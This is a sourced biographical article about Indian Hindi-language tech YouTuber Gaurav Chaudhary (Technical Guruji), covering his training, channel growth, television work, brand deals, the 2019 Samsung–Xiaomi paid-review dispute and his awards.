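# Gaurav Chaudhary (Technical Guruji): from engineering in Dubai to Hindi technology videos

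## Education in Rajasthan and engineering work in Dubai

Gaurav Chaudhary is an Indian video maker who lives in Dubai and explains consumer technology in Hindi on his YouTube channel, Technical Guruji ("guruji" is a respectful word for a teacher). When he started it in October 2015, most technical explanations in India were in English, which many people buying their first smartphones could not easily follow. Shanthi (2022) reported in *Gaurav Chaudhary*, a magazine profile that quotes him at length, that Chaudhary saw English as a huge barrier to understanding technology in India and that the channel had 21.9 million subscribers.

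Chaudhary trained as an engineer before starting the channel, but firm records of those years are scarce. Many of the short biographies online repeat a single paragraph. *Gaurav Chaudhary* (2020), a blog's copy of a volunteer-edited encyclopedia entry as it stood in October 2020, has that paragraph with its footnotes. Entrepreneur India's *Gaurav Chaudhary*, a speaker's biography for a startup conference, has nearly the same sentences in the same order, but with the school's name missing ("He studied at a School"). Much of the wording also appears on Wikitubia, a fan-written encyclopedia of YouTube, under a banner asking for citations. These pages amount to one source, so their agreement is weak evidence.

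### School and degrees

Chaudhary was born in Ajmer, a city in the north-western state of Rajasthan. His birthplace is the best supported of the early facts, as the entry *Gaurav Chaudhary* cites an Economic Times article of November 2019 and a news agency report of June 2019 for it. Wikitubia and *Success story of Technical Guruji*, a profile from about 2021 on the business blog StartupTalky, give his birth year as 1991 without citing a source. That year is consistent with his inclusion on a Forbes India list of people under 30 in February 2020.

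He went to a Kendriya Vidyalaya, one of the schools run by India's central government. Business Insider India's *The story of Technical Guruji who talked his way to the Forbes* (February 2020) mentions this under the subheading "The boy from Hindi Medium". "Hindi medium" is the Indian term for schooling in Hindi. The article gives no other information about the language of his lessons, so the subheading is weak evidence that he first learned technical subjects in Hindi.

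Business Insider India also reported that he studied coding. Wikitubia says he studied the programming language C++ in the 11th grade, when he would have been about sixteen. StartupTalky gives the same grade but doesn't name the language. This would not have been unusual for a boy heading towards an engineering degree.

None of the press profiles mentions a bachelor's degree, which normally precedes a master's in engineering. According to one blog post that cites no sources, he earned a B.Tech, the usual Indian bachelor's degree in engineering, in electronics from Rajasthan Technical University. This is plausible, since electronics would be natural preparation for what he studied next, and if he began the four-year course at seventeen, he would have finished in 2012, the year he reportedly moved to Dubai. But one unsourced blog post is not enough to settle it.

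The evidence for his move to Dubai is only slightly stronger. The year 2012 comes from an unfootnoted sentence in the much-copied paragraph, and StartupTalky repeats it. Business Insider India and Shanthi give no date for his arrival.

By these accounts, he went there to study at the Dubai branch of the Birla Institute of Technology and Science, an Indian engineering university known in India as BITS Pilani after the Rajasthan town where it has its original campus. The prospectus of BITS Pilani, Dubai Campus lists six departments, including electrical and electronics engineering, and an internship programme called Practice School. It also has a section on placements. Indian students at the branch could earn an Indian degree while living near employers in the Gulf. Business Insider India and Shanthi both write "BITS Pilani" without naming a campus, but there is little reason to doubt that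 it was Dubai, since Business Insider India reports that he started work in the city straight after his degree.

He studied microelectronics, the design and manufacture of very small electronic circuits, such as the processor and memory chips in phones and computers. Designers in this field arrange large numbers of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, so that together they store data or carry out calculations. The subject was a respectable grounding for his later videos about what is inside a smartphone, but it did not make him a scientist. The encyclopedia entry of October 2020 listed "Nano-science researcher" first among his occupations without naming a laboratory or publication, and the press profiles do not mention such work.

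Shanthi puts the end of the master's in 2015. That date is better supported than most, because the profile draws on Chaudhary's own account, and he said he decided to start making videos "when the college was done". He reportedly moved in 2012, which leaves three years for a degree that usually takes two. He may have worked for part of that time or studied more slowly, or the year of the move may be wrong. None of the biographies explains the extra year.

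### The Dubai Police: a job or a certificate

Accounts of Chaudhary's first engineering work differ. Business Insider India reports that after his master's he "started working as a security engineer for the Dubai Police". The article names no source for this and doesn't quote him about the job. StartupTalky reports the same job but adds the word "systems" to the title. It also says he started the channel while doing that job, again without naming a source.

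The copied paragraph makes a more limited claim. In the version on Entrepreneur India, Chaudhary "received a certification to work with security systems from the Dubai police" and started a YouTube channel "besides his work". It doesn't name his employer. The October 2020 entry has no footnote for this sentence either. The next footnote comes two sentences later, after a remark about his second channel, and links to a TechRadar report on a YouTube fan event.

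According to Shanthi's profile, Chaudhary finished his degree in 2015 and looked for "interesting hobbies before getting into the corporate world", one of which was making videos. The profile doesn't mention the police or any engineering job.

In the copied sentence, "from the Dubai police" belongs with "certification", but Chaudhary's job is mentioned only a few words away. A hurried reader could easily attach the phrase to "security systems" instead and conclude that he works on the police force's own equipment. StartupTalky makes almost exactly this claim in its opening line, which describes a "career with the security systems of Dubai Police".

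It is harder to establish whether Business Insider India made the same mistake, because its article appeared eight months before the October 2020 copy of the entry. There is weak evidence that the certificate sentence is older than the article. Wikitubia's biography mentions his appearance in YouTube's year-end video for 2018 but not the one for 2019, which the October 2020 entry includes. Wikitubia's editors therefore probably took their text before the later video came out in December 2019, and that text already mentioned the certificate. A journalist could have misread the sentence in February 2020, but this doesn't prove that one did.

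### What a police certificate meant around 2015

The two versions are closer than they look, because the Dubai Police not only employed engineers but for years also licensed the private security trade. Khaleej Times reported that a law of June 2005 banned anyone from providing security services in the emirate without written police approval. Offenders faced up to six months in jail, a fine of 1,000 to 30,000 dirhams, or both. The arrangement was much the same across the United Arab Emirates. The definitions in UAE Legislation's *Federal Law of 2006 Concerning Private Security Companies* (2006) assigned supervision of such companies to a section of the interior ministry or of each emirate's police.

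In ME Construction News' *Law for security guards and providers ‘needed across the Gulf’*, Adel Abdel-Hadi, the managing director of a security consultancy in Dubai, said that Dubai's Law No. 24 of 2008 covers guards, control-room operators, technicians and "engineers of security systems". The last of these is very nearly the title that StartupTalky gives Chaudhary. The law also sets a penalty for working without a licence.

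The force's Department of Protective Systems issued the licences to individuals as well as companies. In 2013, Tavcom, a British training company, signed an agreement to teach foundation and advanced courses in CCTV, or surveillance cameras, in Dubai. According to Security World Market's *Tavcom to provide specialist training for Dubai police* (2013), the courses were meant to bring people up to the standard the department required to license them to install and maintain electronic security systems. The classes took place through a centre based at the Dubai Police Academy, and SecurityInformed (2013) described the intended trainees as local engineers.

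Security World Market's *Tavcom expands presence in U.A.E* (2013) reported an estimate that the centre would train about 1,000 engineers over the following twelve months, and said that it trained contracted workers of various nationalities as well as citizens of Dubai. A foreign engineer in those years could study at a police academy and hold a police licence without ever working for the police. Tavcom had also built an online test of CCTV knowledge, which the police could use to decide what further training a person needed before renewing a licence.

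Demand for people licensed to fit and maintain security cameras was probably rising as Chaudhary finished his degree. *Surveillance cameras in Dubai* (Siassios and Al Tamimi, 2014), written for a law firm's readers, sets out the rules. A 2008 law already required hotels, financial institutions and large department stores to have cameras in specified places, including emergency exits, lobbies, lifts and reception areas, and to keep the footage for at least 31 days. An amendment that took effect on 4 June 2014 extended the duty to residential and office buildings, so many more buildings needed licensed installers. Owners had three months to comply, and fines started at 10,000 dirhams and rose to 30,000.

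A job advertisement on the recruitment site GulfTalent is the most direct evidence that private employers asked for the police credential. A security consultancy in Dubai wanted someone to supervise the installation of cameras, alarms and access controls. Applicants needed a diploma in computer or electronics engineering and at least three years' experience with a "Department of Protective Systems - Dubai Police ID either as an Installer or an Engineer". This is only one advertisement, and a new graduate like Chaudhary would not have had the required experience, but the police ID requirement is what one would expect from the licensing rules.

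The undated advertisement refers to the 2014 amendment, so it cannot be older than that. In January 2017, Security Middle East's *New law governing Dubai security industry launched this month* (2017) reported that a new government body, the Security Industry Regulatory Agency, was replacing the department named in the advertisement and taking over all its licensing functions. The agency now certifies the trade's workers, including CCTV operators and alarm technicians, according to Security Institute's *Security Industry Regulatory Agency*. If the biographies are right that Chaudhary's certificate came from the police, and right about the year he moved, he most likely obtained it between 2012 and the end of 2016, before the agency took over.

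### The likeliest account

Chaudhary more likely had a police certificate than a police job. Engineers needed police approval to install or maintain security systems for a private company in Dubai, so the certificate doesn't imply that he worked for the police. It would also explain why the police appear in the biography of a man with a degree in chip design. He may still have worked for the force, since a department that regulates cameras and alarms presumably has its own engineers. But the only sources for that claim are one unsourced sentence in Business Insider India and a blog that may have repeated it.

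The case is only moderately strong. It depends far more on how licensing worked in Dubai than on any record of Chaudhary himself, and the claim about the certificate also traces back to an unsourced sentence. No biography names a private employer or dates the certificate. The blog post that mentions the B.Tech calls the certificate "Certified Security Systems Engineer (Dubai Police)", but it also cites no source for this.

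Shanthi's profile suggests that Chaudhary did not yet have a job when he started the channel, while the copied paragraph suggests that he did. The profile is the better source because Chaudhary spoke to the magazine, but the remark about the corporate world is the writer's paraphrase, and his quoted words establish only that he had finished studying. The two accounts may differ by only a few months. He finished his degree in 2015 and opened the channel that October, so he could have started it as a hobby while looking for work, taken a job soon afterwards and kept making videos in his spare time. "Corporate world" also fits a private security firm better than a police department. How long he worked as an engineer is unknown, since none of these accounts gives a date for when he stopped.

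## Building the Technical Guruji channel

Chaudhary opened the Technical Guruji channel on 19 October 2015, according to *Technical Guruji YouTube Stats*, a page where vidIQ, a company that sells tools to video makers, republishes YouTube's public figures. He had watched YouTube since 2007 and says in Shanthi's *Gaurav Chaudhary* that he already knew how people made videos for it. Business Insider India dates his idea for a channel to 2012, the year he reportedly moved to Dubai, but gives no source.

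### The first videos

Business Insider India reports that Chaudhary made his first video with Sharmaji Technical, an existing YouTube channel whose owner had reportedly been ahead of him at school. A YouTube video titled "Channel Update - Meet Technical Guruji Gaurav Chaudhary" is dated 20 October 2015, the day after the launch. From its title, it appears to be an established channel introducing him to its audience, which would have helped because a new channel has no subscribers. It is unknown how many of his early viewers came this way.

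Chaudhary chose the name Technical Guruji because he wanted "something that is new and available across all social media channels", and it was available on all of them. His helper's channel name also included the word "Technical", though Chaudhary doesn't mention that as a reason.

In Shanthi's account, the choice of Hindi was the one thing Chaudhary was sure of. He took the rest "by the day", and things slowly started working. Business Insider India instead reports that the first video was "an instant hit" in a country where mobile data was getting cheaper. Shanthi's account of slow progress fits the record better, because the channel took sixteen months to reach its first million subscribers and the big fall in Indian data prices came almost a year after the launch.

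### Two videos a day

By January 2022 Chaudhary was posting two videos a day. The morning video covered a product or news topic, or explained how something works, and the evening video rounded up technology news. He gave wifi, satellites, the internet, the inside of a smartphone and fibre-optic cable as examples of subjects for the explanatory videos.

He told Shanthi that he never used a script, only "bullet points in my head". He recorded his videos uncut, as if talking to a friend, reasoning that nobody does retakes in a conversation. This helps to explain how one presenter could publish so much, because an uncut ten-minute video needs little more than ten minutes of recording and hardly any editing. However, a slip of the tongue or a wrong specification stays in unless he notices it and starts again.

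The upload counts roughly support what he says. Business Insider India counted over 2,800 videos in February 2020, or about 1.8 a day since the launch. By 2 November 2026, vidIQ listed 6,397, or about 1.5 a day since the earlier count. OutlierKit's *Technical Guruji YouTube channel analysis*, an AI-generated report from a company that sells channel statistics, puts the current pace lower still, at 6.9 videos a week, with an average length of just over eleven minutes.

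### What people watched

Other videos drew larger audiences than the explanations of wifi and satellites. Chaudhary's most-viewed video, with 18.0 million views by OutlierKit's count, is "My YouTube Earnings Revealed!! How Much Money I make from YouTube?" from February 2017. A June 2017 video on tracing a stolen phone by its IMEI, the number that identifies a handset to the network, has more than 16 million. A May 2017 warning about the Blue Whale game, an alleged online challenge that press reports linked to teenage suicides, has more than 14 million.

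Two later videos also passed 10 million views. One, from May 2020, is about cleaning his phones and names CarryMinati, a popular Indian YouTube comedian, in its title. The other, from January 2019, is a first look at the Redmi Note 7, an inexpensive Xiaomi phone. It is the only ordinary product video of the five. The other four might also attract people with no interest in comparing phones.

Three of the five came out between February and June 2017, just as the channel was passing its first and second million subscribers. They probably brought in many of those people, although older videos have also had longer to collect views. (vidIQ's own list of top videos starts at 7.11 million views, so it evidently leaves these out.)

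By 2026, new phones drew the most views. In OutlierKit's sample of 120 recent uploads, the most successful first looks at new iPhones reached 1.5 to 2.3 million views, while the news and question-and-answer episodes often got only 18,000 to 80,000. A typical video had about 130,000. Practical advice could still do well, and a warning against buying smartphones in instalments got 842,000. The report's video categories were machine-generated and deserve some caution, but the gap between phone launches and news is too wide to depend on them. The news round-up, half of the daily routine he described in 2022, now draws a smaller audience than phone launches.

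### Growth in subscribers and views

*Technical Guruji*, a page on the fan site Wikitubia, lists the date the channel reached each million subscribers from the first to the twentieth, and credits Social Blade, a website that tracks YouTube's public counts. The site's biography of Chaudhary is weak evidence, but its subscriber dates agree with reports from the time. *World's largest Hindi tech channel 'Technical Guruji' hits 13mn subscribers* (2019), a press release carried by the Indian news agency ANI, appeared eight days after Wikitubia's date for that milestone. Business Insider India's figure of over 15 million, from February 2020, also fits.

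| Date | Subscribers | Average monthly gain since the previous date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2015 | 0 | – | vidIQ |
| 24 February 2017 | 1 million | about 60,000 | Wikitubia |
| 13 November 2018 | 10 million | about 440,000 | Wikitubia |
| 12 June 2019 | 13 million | about 430,000 | Wikitubia |
| 11 January 2020 | 15 million | about 290,000 | Wikitubia |
| 14 November 2020 | 20 million | about 490,000 | Wikitubia |
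| 7 January 2022 | 21.9 million | about 140,000 | *Gaurav Chaudhary* |
| 2 November 2026 | 23.7 million | about 31,000 | vidIQ |

Subscriber growth slowed in the second half of 2019, then picked up sharply in 2020. The channel gained its fastest million subscribers in 31 days, from 29 April to 30 May 2020. The video with CarryMinati's name in the title came out in the middle of that period and may have helped. But India was also under a Covid lockdown, and people stuck at home had more time for YouTube.

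The channel gained few subscribers after 2020, and recently it has gained none overall. vidIQ's monthly figures show a rise of 100,000 in November 2025, a fall of 100,000 in March 2026 and no change in the other ten months to October 2026. Both changes may reflect only a few accounts, because YouTube rounds the public count for a channel of this size to roughly the nearest hundred thousand.

Views followed a similar course. The channel had 1.6 billion views in February 2020, according to Business Insider India, which cited Social Blade, and 4.12 billion on 2 November 2026, according to vidIQ. That is an average of about 31 million views a month between the two dates, almost the same as in the years before. The monthly rate rose above that average and later fell below it. By Wikitubia's dates, the channel took 39 months to reach its first billion views and only 18 to add its second, which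 it completed in July 2020 at about 55 million a month. Over the twelve months to October 2026, it averaged about 16.5 million a month.

The channel had 32.6 million views in September 2026, many more than in the months around it. Apple usually launches new iPhones in September, so this fits the channel's recent dependence on phone launches.

The subscriber count doesn't reflect this decline and is a poor guide to the channel's current audience, because people who lose interest in a channel rarely unsubscribe. In October 2026 the channel had 23.7 million subscribers and 16.7 million views, or about 0.7 views per subscriber, and some of those views came from people who don't subscribe. At its peak in 2019 and 2020, it had at least three views per subscriber each month. A news round-up that Chaudhary posted on 1 November 2026 had about 31,000 views after ten hours, roughly one for every 770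 subscribers.

### His explanations of the channel

Chaudhary has explained the channel's origins and success in different ways. In 2020, Business Insider India reported that he had credited Reliance Jio, a mobile network known for cheap 4G data, as one of the reasons for his success. In 2022, he described the channel as a hobby he took up after his degree to bring "tech to the masses" in a language they understood. When he received a government award in March 2024, he gave the main credit for starting the channel to two government programmes, Digital India and Make in India.

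Jio's commercial service began on 5 September 2016, according to TelecomTalk's *Reliance Jio to Complete 10 Years*. Chaudhary had opened his channel more than ten months earlier, so Jio can't be the reason he started. He doesn't seem to have claimed it was, as the remark reported in 2020 was about his success.

Jio is a much stronger explanation of growth. Video uses far more data than text, so the price of data matters a great deal to anyone who watches on a phone. Written for the media trade the week after the launch, exchange4media's *Will Reliance Jio launch boost India's OTT segment?* (2016; "OTT" means video delivered over the internet) described an introductory offer that made the service free until the end of the year for anyone with a 4G phone. Rival networks then had to cut their own prices. Five years after the launch, Forrester's *Reliance Jio a continued success* (2021) reported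 that the cost of internet access in India had fallen by more than 93 per cent, data use had risen by 1,300 per cent and the number of broadband users had quadrupled. In 2019 Business Insider India reported that Google had called India YouTube's fastest-growing market.

The channel's own dates also fit. It reached its first million subscribers less than six months after Jio's launch and added nine million more in the following 21 months. Without a dated subscriber count from before September 2016, however, it is impossible to tell how much of the acceleration was already under way when Jio arrived.

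Cheap data was available to the viewers of every Indian channel, so it can't explain why Technical Guruji grew so large. Google's *How the Ingenuity of Indian Creators and Fans is Shaping a New Digital Video Wave* describes how falling prices for data and smartphones spread video-making beyond India's biggest cities. The effect on Chaudhary's channel also did not last. Jio had 533.3 million subscribers by 2026, but Technical Guruji did not grow that year. Jio probably made a very large Hindi audience possible, and Chaudhary was well placed to reach it because he had almost a year of daily practice in Hindi before the service opened.

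In exchange4media's *Creator Awards* (2024), Chaudhary says that once manufacturing began and foreign companies started investing, he thought he too could share some of his "own knowledge". The dates are consistent with this explanation. The government launched Make in India, a drive to attract manufacturers, in September 2014 and Digital India, which promotes internet access and online public services, in July 2015, both before the channel began.

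It is doubtful that this was the main motive. Digital India was less than four months old when he opened the channel, so its results had little time to inspire anyone. If he had the idea in 2012, it was older than both programmes. He was also speaking at a government ceremony, where praise for government policy is expected, and he mentioned neither programme when he told the story in 2022. The programmes may have encouraged him, but the hobby and the language barrier explain more convincingly why he started. They also explain why he made the videos in Hindi, which the programmes do not.

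### Was it the first to 10 million?

The best-known claim about the channel is that it was the first technology channel in the world to reach 10 million subscribers. The Indian news channel NewsX reported this on 15 November 2018, two days after the date Wikitubia gives for the milestone, and the claim then appeared in the much-copied biography of Chaudhary.

The claim is false. Tubefilter (2018), a news site about online video, reported in March 2018 that Unbox Therapy, a Canadian technology channel that unpacks and tests gadgets, had celebrated its ten millionth subscriber a month earlier. Chaudhary had between four and five million subscribers at the time and reached ten million almost nine months after Unbox Therapy.

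The copied biography gives a reason to doubt its claim that Chaudhary was the first to pass 10 million subscribers, in November 2018. The sentence just before the claim ranks Technical Guruji ninth among technology channels that September, when it had between eight and nine million subscribers. For the claim to be true, all eight channels ahead of his must still have been below 10 million, and he must have overtaken them all within about two months.

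Later versions were less accurate. IWMBuzz (2019) repeated the sentence in July 2019, changing 10 million to 13 million but keeping the date of November 2018. Someone had evidently updated the number to match the channel's current size without noticing that the sentence was about the past. In its 2024 report on the award, exchange4media wrote that the channel had over 10 million subscribers "by 2017", although it had passed four million only in mid-December that year.

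The more modest claim that Technical Guruji was the most subscribed technology channel in Hindi is better supported. The ANI release of June 2019 ranked it first in the world among Hindi technology channels and second among technology channels in all languages. The release was publicity supplied by the press-release service NewsVoir, and ANI disclaimed responsibility for its content. But a publicist had no reason to place Chaudhary second if he could plausibly have been first. The rise from ninth place is also believable, since he had gained more than four million subscribers in those nine months. If only one technology channel was larger, and it was not in Hindi, the claim about Hindi follows. In November 2026 vidIQ ranked Technical Guruji fifth in technology by subscribers, 133rd in India and 562nd in the world among the channels it tracks.

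## Television, other ventures and ties to brands

In 2017, Chaudhary started a second YouTube channel, called Gaurav Chaudhary, about his personal life. A third channel, TG Short, is for short videos. By 2026, the two smaller channels together had about 5.5 million subscribers and 400 million views, but the main channel still accounted for about nine-tenths of his total views.

In September 2020 he became a columnist for HT Brunch, the weekend magazine of the English-language newspaper Hindustan Times. The headline announcing the column called him the world's largest technology YouTuber, although his own publicity had ranked his channel second a year earlier. It is unclear how long he wrote the column.

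No reliable source names a company that he has founded or invested in.

### The NDTV shows

His most prominent job outside YouTube was with NDTV, an Indian news broadcaster. In June 2023 NDTV and its gadget site, Gadgets 360, announced him as the new face of their technology coverage. According to BestMediaInfo's *NDTV and Gadgets 360 rope in Gaurav Chaudhary aka Technical Guruji* (2023), he was to present two weekly shows, "Gadgets 360 with Technical Guruji" and "Tech with TG", starting on Saturday 10 June. Both would run on the English channel NDTV 24x7 and the Hindi channel NDTV India.

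Chaudhary followed Rajiv Makhni, who had handled NDTV's technology content and hosted shows such as "Gadget Guru" and "Cell Guru", according to afaqs!'s *NDTV & Gadgets 360 signs Gaurav Chaudhary a.k.a Technical Guruji*. Makhni had also written about phones for the Hindustan Times, for which Chaudhary had also worked.

The trade press took nearly all its coverage from one announcement, with some editing. Indian Television's *NDTV & Gadgets 360 exclusively sign Gaurav Chaudhary Technical Guruji* called him "the world's most followed tech influencer", while BestMediaInfo called him "one of the most followed" and afaqs! called him "a popular tech influencer". All three gave the figure of 35 million followers "on the internet", which is presumably the total for his accounts on different sites and includes many people more than once.

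The announcement also said that he would "exclusively be present" on gadgets360.com. This probably kept him from working for rival technology sites. It can't have barred him from publishing anywhere else, because he went on posting to YouTube. Neither his fee nor the length of the contract is public.

"Gadgets 360 with Technical Guruji" was a news programme. NDTV's *Gadgets 360 With Technical Guruji* (2025) describes a January 2025 episode that covered the CES electronics fair in Las Vegas and new phones from OnePlus, answered viewers' questions and gave a tip for saving battery power. Episodes of "Tech with TG" instead spent 17 to 20 minutes on a single subject, such as weather forecasting, hospital machines, farming technology or the use of AI to reduce conflict between people and wild animals. The show resembled his explanatory YouTube videos more than his first looks at new phones.

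*Tech With TG* was meant to be weekly, but NDTV's episode list has eleven episodes between 17 August and 28 December 2024, a period with twenty Saturdays. Unless the list is incomplete, the show was by then closer to fortnightly.

Neither show has had a known episode for almost eighteen months, so both may well have ended, but neither Chaudhary nor NDTV seems to have announced it. The latest known episode of the news programme appeared on NDTV's site on 14 June 2025. Less than six weeks later, exchange4media's *Aayush Ailawadi joins NDTV as AI & Tech Editor* (2025) reported that NDTV had hired a journalist from the India Today Group to lead its technology reporting. The appointment doesn't show that Chaudhary had left, since an editor can run coverage that someone else presents. But the report doesn't mention him, although NDTV had called him the face of the same coverage two years earlier.

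### How a technology reviewer earns money

YouTube sells advertising around videos and pays the channel a share, so this income depends mainly on how many people watch. Broadcasters pay their presenters a fee. The rest of a reviewer's income comes from companies that want them to show or recommend their products.

YouTube's *Watching videos with paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements* defines these arrangements. In a paid product placement, a company gives the video maker money or free products to include its brand or product in a video. An endorsement is a message made for an advertiser that reflects the maker's own opinions or experience. A sponsor pays for all or part of a video, usually without its product appearing in the content. By these definitions, a free phone counts as payment if the company gave it in return for the video.

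In *Smartphone brands get tech gurus to influence purchase decisions*, Barlaskar described an advertisement for the Realme X2 Pro, a phone from late 2019, as "overloaded with positive comments" from YouTube reviewers. Barlaskar doesn't list everyone who appeared in it, but the article's subheading names Technical Guruji among the channels seen in phone advertisements. Ashutosh Harbola, who heads an agency that arranges such deals, told Barlaskar that reviewers cost about a tenth as much as a film star and that audiences see them as a "more authentic voice" when deciding what to buy.

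That second advantage creates the conflict of interest. Viewers trust a reviewer because they expect him to tell them when a phone is bad, and the company is paying for that trust. A reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften his criticism even if nobody asks him to.

Refusing contracts would not entirely remove the problem, because a channel that depends on first looks at new phones needs them early, and manufacturers decide who gets them. Business Insider India also reported that Chaudhary regularly gave away smartphones to keep his audience engaged, but it did not say who paid for them. He may have bought them himself, but if manufacturers donated them, that would be another tie. No public breakdown of his income exists, so the share that comes from companies whose products he reviews is unknown.

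### The quarrel over a Samsung launch

On 28 January 2019, Chaudhary appeared on stage in India to unveil and unbox Samsung's new Galaxy M phones. He also made a video about them for his channel. The same day, Manu Kumar Jain, head of rival phone maker Xiaomi in India, wrote on Twitter that it was "ironical" to see technology bloggers praise products on stage at launches, "maybe influenced by monetary payment". He wrote that users depended on reviewers to be honest and asked, "How can this be termed as 'unbiased' media?"

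Jain did not name anyone, but PiunikaWeb, a technology news site that followed the dispute as it happened, thought the timing made it clear that he meant Chaudhary. Other users named Chaudhary in their replies, and one wrote that he had changed completely and now put money first.

Chaudhary didn't answer PiunikaWeb's request for comment. The site instead quoted a 28 January post in which he said that people who try to bring you down only show that "you stand above them". The post also wished his followers good morning, so he may have written it before he went on stage, in which case it wasn't a reply to Jain's criticism.

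His next move was easier to connect with the dispute. On 30 January he posted a picture of a broken Redmi Note 7, a new Xiaomi phone, and complained of its "poor built quality". In the video that followed, he bent the phone with his hands until it broke. The title described its performance as "POWERFUL" and its design as "WEAK". The video became one of his five most viewed, and the quarrel probably helped.

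Many viewers saw the test as revenge. In *People Are Hating Technical Guruji After Xiaomi Head Slammed Him*, Sachdeva (2019) collected their reactions, including a request to see the same test on Samsung's Galaxy M20 and an unsupported accusation that Samsung had paid him to help sell that phone.

Chaudhary said he had tested the phone because Xiaomi's marketing videos made it look very hard to break. He offered to test phones from any other brand that made such claims, and said he was buying more Redmi Note 7s in case his was faulty. He also shared another person's test of the phone and still called it "an amazing device with great specs".

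This was a reasonable defence of the test, since a company that advertises a phone's toughness has little reason to object when a reviewer tries to break it. But Chaudhary chose to run the test two days after Xiaomi's Indian head had criticised him, and bending a Galaxy M20 in the same video would have been fairer. He also left Jain's question unanswered. According to Sachdeva, he had not officially addressed the criticism as of 31 January, and no later answer is on record.

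Jain was hardly a neutral critic. Electronics For You's *Xiaomi’s Manu Jain Takes a Dig at the Unbiased Media and Influencers* pointed out that the Galaxy M10 and M20 were Samsung's attempt to recover in the market for phones under 15,000 rupees, where they competed directly with Xiaomi's Redmi phones. Marketing Mind reported that within days of the launch, Xiaomi was mocking the Galaxy M phones online and promoting the Redmi Note 7 against them. One blogger replied to Jain that Xiaomi's own bloggers "are paid too", though he gave no evidence. Electronics For You added that Xiaomi calls its fans brand ambassadors, but the comparison is weak because an enthusiastic customer doesn't claim to be an independent reviewer.

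The next day, Beast of Traal, a blogger with long experience in public relations, published the fullest defence of Chaudhary, *A CEO’s rant about unbiased bloggers vs. the current state of media*. He pointed out that Makhni, then still NDTV's technology presenter, had also gone on stage for a phone company, Centric, and then written about it in his newspaper column. He also wrote that newspapers ran stories that suited their advertisers, and that India had no disclosure rules like those the US Federal Trade Commission enforced. He thought it unfair to single out one YouTuber who happened to have appeared for a competitor.

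Yet the same blogger agreed with Jain about the principle. He thought reviewers should disclose every payment, even one that hasn't changed their opinion, and let the audience judge. This is the better position. Jain's commercial motive and the habits of other journalists explain why the attack was selective, but a paid reviewer is still not independent.

No one has established whether Samsung paid Chaudhary. Jain wrote only "maybe", and the blogger said he didn't know. Samsung probably had to offer something to get a presenter with 11 million subscribers on stage. YouTube's definitions concern payment for videos, so they might not cover a fee for the appearance alone, but viewers of his Galaxy M video would still have had good reason to want to know about it.

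According to Business Insider India, Chaudhary had taught his viewers about paid reviews before Jain criticized him. The article doesn't name those videos or describe the standard he set in them, so it is unclear whether he broke his own rules. But viewers he had warned about other people's paid reviews could have expected him to say plainly whether Samsung was paying him.

### The Realme campaign

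Five years later Chaudhary appeared openly in a phone company's advertising. Storyboard18's *SRK and YouTuber Technical Guruji collaborate to unveil Realme’s new smartphone* (February 2024) reported on his advertisement for the Realme 12 Pro series with Shah Rukh Khan, one of India's best-known film stars. The advertisement jokingly reverses Chaudhary's reputation for plain explanations. He begins to list the phone's features in his usual manner, but Khan interrupts because he can't follow the jargon, then imitates him and explains the phone in simpler language. afaqs!'s *SRK and Technical Guruji unbox realme's new smartphone* gives Khan's opening line as "Let's start again", a play on the "let's begin" that opens Chaudhary's videos.

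The advertisement was part of a nine-minute video on Realme's YouTube channel, in which Chaudhary interviewed Khan about his interests and preferences. Khan had been the company's brand ambassador since May 2023.

Viewers who see a film star sell a phone on the manufacturer's channel are unlikely to mistake it for an independent review, so the Realme campaign was more transparent than the Samsung launch, where Chaudhary presented the phones on stage and then covered them on his own channel. He has a conflict of interest when he reviews phones from Realme or its competitors elsewhere. The conflict also extended to NDTV, because the presenter it had made the face of its technology coverage eight months earlier was now advertising a phone. It is not known what Realme paid him, or whether he mentioned the deal when he later discussed its phones.

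### The published fortunes

Indian websites regularly publish figures for Chaudhary's wealth, but none has a known basis. In July 2023, FreshersLive's *Technical Guruji Net Worth in 2023 How Rich is He Now?* (2023) put it at 45 million dollars "according to our research", but did not describe any research. That September, the news site DNA (2023) gave a figure of 360 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) and credited another site, YourStory. A figure of 369 crore also circulates, but the most common is 356 crore, which Sharma (2025) repeated in *Technical Guruji’s net worth rivals Bollywood stars at Rs 356 crore*.

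These figures may all be the same guess of 45 million dollars, converted at different exchange rates. That is about 356 crore rupees at 79 rupees to the dollar, 360 crore at 80 and 369 crore at 82. The rupee passed through all three rates during 2022, so even the figures published later may be conversions from that year.

The figure of 356 crore spread widely in April 2024 through a list of rich Indian video makers compiled by a wealth-management startup. The comedian Tanmay Bhat came first with 665 crore and Chaudhary second. Bhat called his own figure "wildly off" (Rawat, 2024, *Tanmay Bhat reacts to reports about his net worth*). Another creator, Apoorva Mukhija, has since denied reports that she was worth 41 crore, according to Storyboard18. These denials are a good reason to distrust lists of this kind. They don't prove that Chaudhary's figure is wrong, and he doesn't appear to have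 commented on it.

FreshersLive attributed the fortune of 356 crore rupees (45 million dollars) largely to YouTube, which seems unlikely given his audience. His three channels had about 4.4 billion views in total by 2026. To accumulate that much from advertising, he would have had to earn about ten dollars per thousand views and spend none of it, and videos for an Indian audience usually earn far less. Business Insider India's 2020 description of him as a millionaire is much more plausible, though it also cited no source and gave no figure. A fortune as large as FreshersLive claimed would have to come mostly from brand deals, television or other income, and there are no public figures for any of these.

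## Awards and teaching students about AI

Chaudhary's public honours are much better documented than his wealth. Between 2018 and 2024, YouTube, a business magazine and the Indian government recognised him. In February 2025, the government chose him to explain artificial intelligence to school students in a national broadcast.

### YouTube Rewind

From 2010 to 2019, YouTube ended each year with Rewind, a short film about the people and trends popular on the site. It released the 2018 film on 6 December, about three weeks after Technical Guruji reached ten million subscribers. According to YouTube's *Surprise, baby* (2018), the company had asked some of the site's biggest names what they would want to see if they controlled Rewind. YouTube picked the cast, so a place in the film was closer to an invitation than a prize. The cast list has more than a hundred entries, including Technical Guruji,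 the Indian comedian Bhuvan Bam and the American technology reviewer Marques Brownlee.

Within a week the film had over ten million dislikes, more than any other video on the site, and many viewers complained about stale trends and missing stars. Brownlee, who had a prominent part in it, said that Rewind had become "a giant ad for YouTube". If he was right, YouTube wanted people advertisers would like, and a presenter of phone videos was an easy choice.

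YouTube also ranked creators that year. The Quint's *Indian Amit Bhadana in Top 10 YouTube Creators of 2018* reported that Bhadana, a comedian, led the Indian list with 11.8 million subscribers, ahead of Bam with over 11.2 million. Technical Guruji, which had just over ten million subscribers at the time, was also near the top, so the order is consistent with a ranking by subscriber count.

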